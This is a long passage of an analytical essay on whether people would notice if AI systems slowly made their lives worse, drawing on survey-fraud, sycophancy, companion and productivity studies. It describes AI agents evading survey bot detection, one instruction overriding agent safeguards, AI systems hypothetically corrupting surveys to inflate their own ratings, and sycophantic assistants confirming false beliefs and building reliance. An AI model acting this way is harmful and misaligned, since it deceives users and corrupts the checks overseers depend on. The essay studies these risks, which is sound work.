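Yet Case and Deaton were the first to document the reversal, about 16 years after it began, according to the review *Deaths of Despair*. Nobody had hidden the deaths, but national life expectancy was still improving for most of that time, so somebody had to separate middle-aged white people from everyone else to find the rise. The public discussion that followed was mostly about white people, even though *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic* reports that deaths in midlife among Native Americans had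 risen by 34% since 2000, more than in any other group.

This case is a problem for the detection objection. People felt the decline and the official records were complete, yet combining those records took a decade and a half, even in a country with many economists.

### Survey answers written by machines

The teeth that Needleman measured and the blood tests of Flint's children were independent checks, because the samples did not come from the petrol sellers or the waterworks. A survey of how people are doing is also an independent check and costs much less, but it works only if people answer it.

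In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether AI could answer online surveys undetected. He built a program that gave a language model a made-up age, income, education and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. The program moved the mouse like a person, paused as if reading, and made typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the trick questions that survey companies use to catch careless or automated respondents. When a question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. When asked to do things few people can do, such as reciting the Constitution, it nearly always declined.

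Westwood then added one sentence telling the program never to answer negatively about China. The share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86% to 12%. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each, 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

That last result is less damaging to the detection objection than it sounds, because the race was nearly tied and a tiny change could reverse the order. Hiding a real decline takes far more manipulation. Suppose average life satisfaction in a survey of 1,500 people has dropped from 7.0 to 6.5 out of 10. To bring the average back to 7.0, somebody would have to replace about 214 of the respondents, one in seven, with fakes who all answer 10, and that many perfect scores would look odd.

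Several groups have since tried to find out how often AI really answers surveys. Their results conflict, partly because they looked for different things.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Automated check on 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms | 11–16% AI agents or bots on Amazon's MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
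| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | AI-detection tests on seven platforms | 6–41% of respondents failed, against 2.4% of people tested in person |
| Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Survey workers' donated ChatGPT histories matched to 712,930 submissions | AI help in 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise in over three years |

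The reassuring result in the first row has a conflict of interest behind it, because Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, paid for the study and built the detection tool. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that nobody can verify the findings while Prolific keeps the tool from outside researchers. The tool did classify all 249 test surveys correctly, and the suspicious answers on MTurk looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of modern AI. Guntuku's evidence is more direct, but it probably misses people who run large numbers of fake accounts, since they are unlikely to give researchers their chat histories.

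Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. To do damage, they say, it would also have to repeatedly open accounts, build believable histories and get past device checks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply. Still, the distinction is a good one, and Westwood himself notes that fake respondents would have to get into a panel and then happen to be picked.

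Taking the survey is no longer an obstacle for AI. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small, freely available models on a single computer. The models passed the trick questions in a test survey in all 600 runs, which took about three hours altogether. The AI agents that *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested in a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys that weren't meant for them, but Westwood found that simple instructions can override such safeguards. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that programs imitating a whole person could reduce the accuracy of the usual text detectors to close to chance, but still left traces in how they behaved. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*,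 compared three ways of removing false respondents from a poll of 11,114 people and found that none was reliable. Matching names to voter records increased the error because it removed real people.

As of late 2026, AI could cheaply corrupt many online surveys, but on most platforms it apparently hasn't. Today's cheats mostly want a few dollars for filling in a form. An AI system that its owners judge by reported life satisfaction would have a much stronger reason to corrupt surveys, and probably a bigger budget.

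### Official figures and the people who don't answer

Westwood thinks surveys that pick addresses or phone numbers at random are probably immune, because a fake respondent can't volunteer for them. The big official surveys work this way. Each month, interviewers for the US Current Population Survey, which produces the unemployment rate, try to visit or phone about 60,000 randomly chosen households.

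Fewer and fewer of those households reply. Between 2015 and 2025 the response rate fell from 87% to 69%, and the rate for the matching survey of employers fell from 62% to 42%, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. In November 2025, just after a government shutdown, the household rate was 64%, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

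When fewer people answer a survey, a change has to be bigger before anyone can be sure it is real. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the unemployment rate, used to require that its survey be able to distinguish a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points from chance. In April 2025 it relaxed this to 0.3 points, or about half a million people. Such surveys should catch small, widespread harms, but the smallest of these are becoming too small for them to detect.

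Survey figures can be right on average despite a low response rate if the people who refuse are like the people who answer. Studies have found little bias in the unemployment rate so far, although GAO points out that the ones it reviewed stop at 2021. But Brookings describes researchers who linked survey responses to tax records and found that, since 2020, the pattern of refusals had made incomes look higher than they were. The Census Bureau then published corrected weights. Nobody had set out to inflate the figure, and the researchers caught the error because they had a second source to compare the survey with.

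The decline in survey responses can be reversed. Responses to Britain's Labour Force Survey fell to about 44,000 in the summer of 2023 but had recovered to 77,927 by the end of 2025, close to their level before the pandemic, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026). The statistics office still labels the results "in development" and advises people to use them alongside tax records.

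Another worry, besides refusals, is that governments run the surveys by which voters judge them. Argentina has shown how quickly a government can take over an index. In the United States, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, after a weak jobs report, and the departments responsible abolished three advisory committees of outside experts and data users that year. The figures still appear reliable. All 14 specialists GAO interviewed agreed that the Bureau's methods follow accepted practice, and 12 found the results accurate enough for decision-making. But GAO also found that the Bureau had no plan for replacing the advice it had lost.

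Records can only partly replace surveys as response rates fall, because they can't show whether a person without a job is looking for one. The Bureau already corrects its employer survey every year against unemployment-insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. In February 2026 this lowered its estimate of employment in March 2025 by 0.5%. The method works well today, but in the measurement scenario AI systems run the companies that file the records. Each household that stops answering surveys would then make the statistics depend a little more on those companies.

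### Cheaper counting

AI also makes counting easier, and this may be the objector's best reply. The deaths that Case and Deaton found were in official records for years before anyone sorted them the right way. A local newspaper or a patients' group could now, with little effort, have an AI system check every combination of age, race, education and cause of death each month, without first guessing where to look. People also wouldn't be limited to what they hear about their own 150 friends. If 110 people with separate circles of friends pooled their news of deaths, they could detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% in one year, and software could do the pooling.

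There are early signs of this kind of work. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) describes a free map of homes likely to contain lead, made from public data and checked against children's blood tests in 11 states. In October 2026 a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had invented most of its data. It had been publishing since June, and its numbers had reached the New York Times's polling averages and AI chatbots' answers about 15 election races. According to *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026), FiftyPlusOne, an outside website that averages polls, had received the firm's raw data only five days before the admission and was already asking questions about it.

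An automated search would also raise many false alarms. With the 5% test used above, a program that checks 1,000 groups in which nothing has changed will flag about 50 of them. People would have to demand much stronger evidence before acting, or recheck each alarm with fresh data.

Even when analysis is cheap, people still have to collect the observations. Needleman needed teeth, and investigators in Flint needed water and blood samples. Having AI simulate respondents would be cheaper than interviewing people, but Smith found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. They would also be useless for detecting a decline that nobody had yet written about, because the model would have no information on it. Westwood prefers to verify that respondents are real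 people, and he says in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology exists and only the will is missing. Visiting households is slower and more expensive, but a society that wanted an independent check on its AI systems could pay for many visits with the money those systems save.

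## When the systems being judged also shape the judgement

An interviewer who visits a home can check that a real person is answering the questions, but AI may have shaped the answers. People ask AI assistants about their health, their partners and their work, and some confide in AI companions. So one reply to the detection objection is that people's sense of how their lives are going comes partly from the systems they would have to judge.

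AI could shape that sense in three ways. Take the woman who is still limping a year after the hospital's software sent her home too early. She might ask an AI assistant whether this is normal and be told something false, such as that most patients limp for two years. The assistant might instead flatter her by praising her recovery and agreeing that her sister, who wants her to complain, is being negative. Or she might spend her evenings with an AI companion because it hurts to walk to her friends' houses, and find it pleasant enough that she stops missing them.

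Her knee hurts in every case, but false facts take away the standard she would have used to recognise that something had gone wrong. Flattery makes her give less weight to the pain and the quarrel, but removes neither. The companion could do more damage, because it might remove the loneliness that could have made her notice her life was shrinking. A good enough substitute could therefore stop people feeling a decline at all, whereas false facts and flattery mostly distort how they interpret it.

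### False beliefs in Claude conversations

The largest study of how AI assistants affect people's judgement comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant studied, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to leave the user with false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for false beliefs meant, for example, that the assistant had confirmed a delusion.

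The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They then took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and compared approval rates with the average.

| Type of harm | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it seemed to have happened |
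|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions handed to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

The percentages come from the December sample and the approval results from the rated sample, so harm to moral judgements has an approval result even though the December sample contained no cases of it.

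A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The problem was also most common in the areas where, according to the detection objection, people should judge well. Potential for the problem, at moderate severity or worse, appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software.

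Users' approval ratings depended on whether they had noticed the harm. People who regretted letting Claude write to an ex-partner gave low ratings, though this is partly built into the method, since the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. People who had come to believe something false, and had sometimes lost money or ended relationships over it, mostly still believed it and gave high ratings. They presumably felt those losses, but they didn't blame the conversation. A company that trained its AI on these ratings would therefore learn about the mistakes its users had caught and reward the ones they had missed. The same problem arose with Christiano's financial advisers, who learned to avoid only recognisable fraud.

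Sharma and colleagues make the connection to Christiano's essay, and they also tested whether training pushes models toward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to bring out such answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then chose among these using a preference model, a program that companies train to predict which answers people would rate highly. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much. This training signal was therefore less harmful than raw approval suggested, but it gave no reliable protection.

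The study has other limits. Claude rated its own conversations, so the check was not fully independent. On a test set, its ratings were within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed anyone who regretted something later and never told Claude. Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because of the models or because different people were leaving ratings.

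Claude rarely invented the false beliefs, and more often agreed too enthusiastically with something the user already believed, most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. The study is therefore better evidence about flattery than about false facts. People also don't accept everything an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, cites one experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, and another in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This scepticism gives some protection against clumsy lies, but much less against a plausible false figure for how long patients usually limp.

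### Flattery about quarrels

AI researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common it is. Across 11 AI models, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. The voters had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

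They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read an AI reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of live chat. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

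| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, flattered compared with criticised | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect if their memories made them less susceptible to flattery, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could explain this. Flattery also affected what people wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

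Labelling the reply as AI made people trust it less but didn't reduce its effect. Argentines who distrusted the official inflation rate did better, because they knew it was too low and could add the missing 10 points. People in the flattery experiments couldn't make a similar correction. They often called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair", rated the quality of its answers 9 to 15% higher, and said they were about 13% more likely to use it again.

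The experiments can't show how much of the gap flattery caused. For the live chats in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed one AI to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had no neutral version to compare, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. They also didn't check whether anyone later apologised, and they tested models from 2025 or earlier.

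The user still feels the effects of the quarrel, and so does the friend who never gets an apology. The user's AI hasn't flattered this friend, and she may complain or stop calling, either of which would be a warning. But if she asks her own AI about the quarrel, each of them may become more certain that the other is to blame.

People who keep returning to an adviser may also come to rely on it more. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number between 0 and 1, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

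next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + c × (1 − reliance)

Here c is how strongly each message builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. If c is 0.05, d is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance, reliance reaches 37% after ten rounds and levels off at about 71%. No single round adds more than 5 percentage points. Oberman describes someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them good, stops checking, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver has had no bad journeys to complain about, and would discover the loss only when the directions failed.

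In this model, an adviser that earns approval in every round gains from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the effort. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy is just to answer the questions if a session has fifteen rounds, but to build reliance if it has sixteen. Making the system forget the user often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. The model is theoretical and leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, so it can't show how much reliance real assistants create.

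### Companions and loneliness

An AI companion could hide a decline in someone's friendships only if it relieved the loneliness. Randomised trials have mostly found that it doesn't.

In a trial of 296 first-semester students, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks, some chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI showed more empathy than the human partners, and students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling, but their loneliness didn't fall. The researchers think having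 somebody to care for may matter as much as being cared for. They warn that students have plenty of people to meet, and that a chatbot might help someone more isolated.

An earlier trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people either to chat every day with Replika, an AI companion, or to play word games. After three weeks, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

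A much larger study did find signs of attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the AI's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points on each measure. Their moods improved a little after each conversation, but after a month their emotional and social health was no better than that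 of people with the cold versions. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

These participants could feel that the AI had become less enjoyable, and their answers to the health questionnaires correctly showed no benefit. Some of them wanted to continue anyway, so people can't be relied on to drop whatever isn't helping them. But these participants could mostly see how the companion was affecting them.

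The trials lasted only weeks, and harm might take longer to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 users took the second survey, though the researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts. It is also possible that people whose lives were getting worse turned to companions more. If companion use did lower well-being, that also counts against the idea of a perfect substitute, because the users themselves reported feeling worse.

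A future AI companion might relieve loneliness completely. Its users would then report no decline in their lives, even if they had fewer human relationships. Whether their lives had become worse would depend on whether having fewer human relationships is a loss for people who are content with that.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how AI is affecting them without any false facts or flattery. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer on average with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 40%. The developers believed AI had sped them up, as *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) recounts.

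The developers could easily have got this wrong. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and no developer did the same task both ways. They could feel how the work was going, but not how long it would have taken otherwise. METR could estimate that only by randomly choosing which tasks allowed AI and averaging over many tasks.

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers who had also been in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. The true gains may well have been larger, because developers held back from the experiment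 the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers were running several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

The developers did have some idea of where AI helped, even if they were poor at judging its overall effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the later data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time.

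### From one mistake to a whole life

In each of these cases, researchers found the error by using information other than the user's impression of the AI. METR had recorded times, Cheng and colleagues had strangers' votes, and the companion trials had comparison groups. The people in the studies usually lacked these checks, but others could still make them. In the measurement scenario, AI also corrupts the checks, for instance by answering surveys in place of people, which none of these experiments shows.

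People also misjudge a conversation much more easily than a life, because to believe that a miserable life is going well, they would have to make many mistakes in the same direction. A developer who is wrong about the speed of one task will still notice if the project is six months late. Someone who wrongly thinks she won an argument will notice if her friends stop inviting her.

People's mistakes about different parts of their lives tend to cancel out when averaged, unless the mistakes have a common source. Suppose someone rates 20 parts of her life from 0 to 10, and each rating is typically off by 2 points, at random. Her average is then typically off by only about 0.4 points (2 ÷ √20). But if she discusses all 20 with one assistant that makes everything seem a point better than it is, her average stays a point too high however many parts she rates. Nobody has measured whether assistants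 do this to people's view of their whole lives. The Claude data give some reason for concern, because they include people who consulted the AI about their health, work, children and relationships before almost every decision, though the data also suggest that such people are rare.

### Copying the people who do well

Even someone who badly misjudges her own life might see that her neighbour's is going better. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson argues that such comparisons would limit the damage AI does to culture. He predicts that people whom AI exploits will be "visibly doing quite badly" and will lose status and economic influence. People who choose AI products that help them flourish will visibly do well, and others, including later generations, will copy them.

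The argument doesn't require people to be right about themselves or to understand how the AI works. The student trial gives it a little support. After the trial, the students who had texted another person were the most likely to carry on, and theirs was the only activity that had reduced loneliness. But they were continuing something they had tried, which is easier than copying somebody else.

The comparison works best for large harms. Suppose heavy users of a flattering AI have a 12% chance of breaking up with their partner in a given year, and everyone else has a 10% chance. By the same statistical standard as in the deaths example, an observer would have to follow about 3,000 people in each group for a year to detect the difference. If the heavy users' chance were 30%, about 50 people in each group would be enough. People could notice the larger harm in their own town, but they would need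 a study to detect the smaller one.

They also have to agree on what counts as doing well. Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that culture largely determines what people want, so if AI systems produce most of the culture, they will also influence whom people admire. Wealth might not protect anyone from this, since anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn very little already influence some very rich people. Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that produce the culture, and that people whose ideas badly harm them still tend to lose influence. His answer is convincing for an AI habit that leaves someone unable to work, but weaker for one that makes people richer and lonelier, because their neighbours will notice the wealth more easily than the loneliness.

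Another commenter considered why French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges. They would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered them, but witty writers were scarce. The commenter hoped that AI would make good writing so abundant that people could choose whatever favoured human interests. But the same abundance would also give every reader a witty writer who flattered them, and people in the experiments on quarrels preferred the flatterer.

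Davidson constructed a version of this worry to test his own view. In it, people don't want to hear that AI is harming humanity's prospects, so companies stop offering AI that tells them. The few who still use truthful AI warn everyone else, who treat the warnings as attacks. People who hand more control to AI also gain an advantage over their neighbours, even though humanity as a whole loses influence. Copying successful people would then make things worse, because the most successful would be those who had handed over the most control. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely to be a major risk. He argued that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty might extend to other subjects.

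The comparison also fails if nobody is left to compare with, as happened with leaded petrol. Something similar has begun to happen with AI at work. METR's second experiment gave unreliable results partly because some developers would no longer work without AI, even for a study. A society that wanted to know how AI was affecting people's lives would need some people who lived without it, and would have to find them while people were still willing to try.

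## Slow decline, changing expectations and false alarms

People who have no neighbours living without AI can still compare the present with the past, but this comparison can mislead them in two ways. They may get used to each small loss until a worse life seems normal. Or they may believe that life is getting worse when it isn't, and make this mistake so often that nobody can learn much from their complaints.

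### A reference point that moves

A reference point is the level of something that a person treats as normal. A patient who is still limping three months after surgery will worry if she expected to walk properly after one month, but not if she expected to limp for a year. A reference point may fall as conditions worsen, so people may not notice a slow decline. If it stayed fixed, losses would add up and people would eventually notice any decline, however slow.

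A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose conditions start at 100 points and fall by *d* points every year. People feel the gap between their reference point and the present. Then the reference point moves a fraction *a* of the way towards present conditions. The gap therefore changes like this:

next year's gap = (1 − a) × this year's gap + d

The gap grows until the amount people get used to each year, *a* times the gap, equals the new loss, *d*. It then levels off at *d*/*a*.

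Suppose *a* is 0.3 and people notice a gap only when it reaches 5 points. If conditions fall by 1 point a year, the gap is 1 point in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 2.2 in the third, and it levels off at about 3.3. After 30 years conditions have fallen by 30 points, but life still seems only slightly worse than normal. If conditions fall by 3 points a year, the gap passes 5 points in the second year.

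| Fall per year | Gap levels off at | People notice in | Total lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.3 points | Never | – |
| 1.6 points | 5.3 points | Year 8 | 12.8 points |
| 2 points | 6.7 points | Year 4 | 8 points |
| 3 points | 10 points | Year 2 | 6 points |

In the model, people can also stop noticing a decline. If conditions fell by 3 points a year for five years and then stayed where they were, the gap would peak at 8.3 points and drop below 5 within two years, even though everyone would still be 15 points worse off.

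These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *a* or the noticing threshold for people's lives as a whole. But whatever their values, the model implies that fast change is easier to notice than slow change. If AI made life much worse within a few years, people would have little time to get used to it, though they would also have less time to act.

### Fish that used to be common

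The best-known examples of moving reference points come from fishing. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the natural level and measured later losses from there, so nobody added up the losses across generations.

Researchers later looked for the same pattern in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had become much scarcer over about 60 years. They asked 108 fishers from three generations which species and fishing sites had been depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species as young ones, and four times as many sites. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large fish had once been common there. *Quantifying Species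 Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also found that older fishers perceived a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a similar difference in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishers who used beach nets, 73% recognised that people had overfished one shark species. Beginners thought the shark was naturally rare. They now targeted some fish that earlier fishers had ignored or used as bait.

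The young fishers had never seen the sharks, and the old fishers still knew what had happened. In these cases the reference point moved mainly because new people replaced old ones, which takes decades, rather than because people forgot. So this kind of shift could hide a decline that lasted two generations, but would do little to hide one that lasted ten years, since most adults would remember the time before.

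Young people don't always miss a slow decline, either. In Sainte-Marie, Madagascar, 93% of the men and all of the women interviewed for *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* said that fish had become scarcer. More than half of the men could name species that had vanished from the area, and together they gave 31 names. These people depended on the fish for food and income, and many of the men had to fish further offshore. The losses in the measurement scenario are to health, safety and money, which people also have strong reasons to follow.

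### Five years to get used to strange weather

Reference points can also move within a person's lifetime, and with weather they seem to move quickly. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from people in the United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted posts about the weather and compared the temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week and with temperatures in the years since.

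People wrote more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. In cold weeks, a temperature 3°C below the old average drew extra comment at first, but this stopped once a county had experienced such temperatures for more than five years in a row. People seemed to judge the weather by what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years counted most. Remarks about unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, although that estimate was less precise.

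To check whether people had stopped talking about the weather because it no longer bothered them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention it. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still bothered people after they had stopped talking about it.

People continued to feel worse but no longer treated the cause as unusual, so the first step of the detection objection still worked but the second failed. This fits the unease version of Christiano's scenario better than the hidden-misery version, because people feel worse but cannot point to a change.

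In the simple model, which is only a rough guide, the gap people feel when conditions change steadily is the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the experiences that set their reference point. With *a* at 0.3, that age is 3.3 years. If it were four years and the country warmed by 0.05°C a year, each year would seem only 0.2°C warmer than normal, even after 80 years and 4°C of warming. Moore and colleagues calculated this more fully, using 40 simulations of the 21st century under high emissions. Ordinary variation largely masked the warming that people would notice, and on average 26% of years would seem *cooler* than normal.

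But Twitter posts show what people find worth saying, not what they know. Someone may stop mentioning hot summers and still remember that summers were cooler in childhood. The study also covered only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

### Changes that arrive as events

A flood is easier to notice than a slow trend, partly because it either happens or doesn't. *Informing the Boiling Frog* and the paper it describes look at whether presenting a slow trend in the same either/or terms helps people see it. The idea came partly from a Princeton undergraduate who talked to long-term residents, searched old newspapers, and found that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over the past century. The town had seen few dramatic climate disasters, but residents felt the loss of the skating.

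*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports an experiment in which people saw one of two charts about an invented town. One showed its winter temperatures over the years, and the other showed whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends, but people who saw the lake chart still thought that climate change had affected the town more. They even thought that the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

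*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations among 799 people. A person who had seen the lake chart would give a higher rating than a person from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the chart made no difference. In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to think that the trend had shifted suddenly, and they agreed more on the year. The trend was real but had not shifted suddenly, so an illusion was helping people to see it.

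This favours the detection objection, because many gradual losses reach people as events. A hospital that slowly gets worse eventually cancels an operation, and a family that slowly gets poorer eventually misses the rent. People who have got used to the slow decline may still notice these events. But the participants saw many winters on one chart, which nobody sees in daily life, and in Princeton somebody had to go to the archives before such a chart could be made.

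### Content with very little

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, has raised the more troubling possibility that people also adjust what they want. Someone who has been poor all her life may stop hoping for things she can't have and honestly say she is satisfied. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. If AI systems slowly made people poorer or lonelier, adaptive preferences could keep reported life satisfaction high without anyone faking a survey. This would give the hidden-misery version one of the explanations it lacks.

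In *Health*, Sen (2002) applied a similar argument to illness. A patient's own view of her health may differ from a doctor's, and he warned that illness statistics based on patients' own reports can be "extremely misleading". His evidence included a comparison of Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy in India and a life expectancy of about 74 years, yet people there reported more illness than in any other state. People in Bihar lived shorter lives but reported the least illness. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2022) finds that this pattern has persisted over the years, with reported illness well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar.

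It is less clear that adaptation explains the difference. People in Kerala live longer, so more of them reach the age at which chronic illness is common. They may also see doctors more often, and someone who has never had a blood pressure test can't report high blood pressure. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's reports with their test results and found far more high blood pressure and lung disease than people had reported. But missed diagnoses could explain that gap even if no one had lowered their standards.

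*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found in Indian survey data that people with no schooling reported more illness than the most educated. This contradicts another implication of Sen's view, that poor and uneducated people should report less illness than their better-off neighbours. Hardship evidently hadn't stopped people with no schooling from noticing that they were ill.

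So low expectations probably explain only part of the difference between the states. Still, someone who relied on people's own reports would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala, while records of births and deaths would show the reverse. That is a good reason not to use reported satisfaction or health as the only check on an AI system.

### Losses that people don't get used to

People don't fully adapt to every harm. Psychologists and economists have followed the same people for many years, especially in Germany and Britain, and found that life satisfaction falls when people lose their jobs or become seriously disabled. It often recovers somewhat, but on average it doesn't return to where it was, even years later. A bad enough decline in wealth or health would bring harms of this kind.

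People can eventually notice a slow decline if even a small part of their reference point stays fixed. In the example where people never noticed a decline of 1 point a year, the whole reference point adjusted. If a fifth of it stays at the original level and the rest adjusts as before, the gap includes a fifth of everything people have lost, so it keeps growing. It reaches 5 points, enough for people to notice, in the twelfth year, by which time they have lost 12 points.

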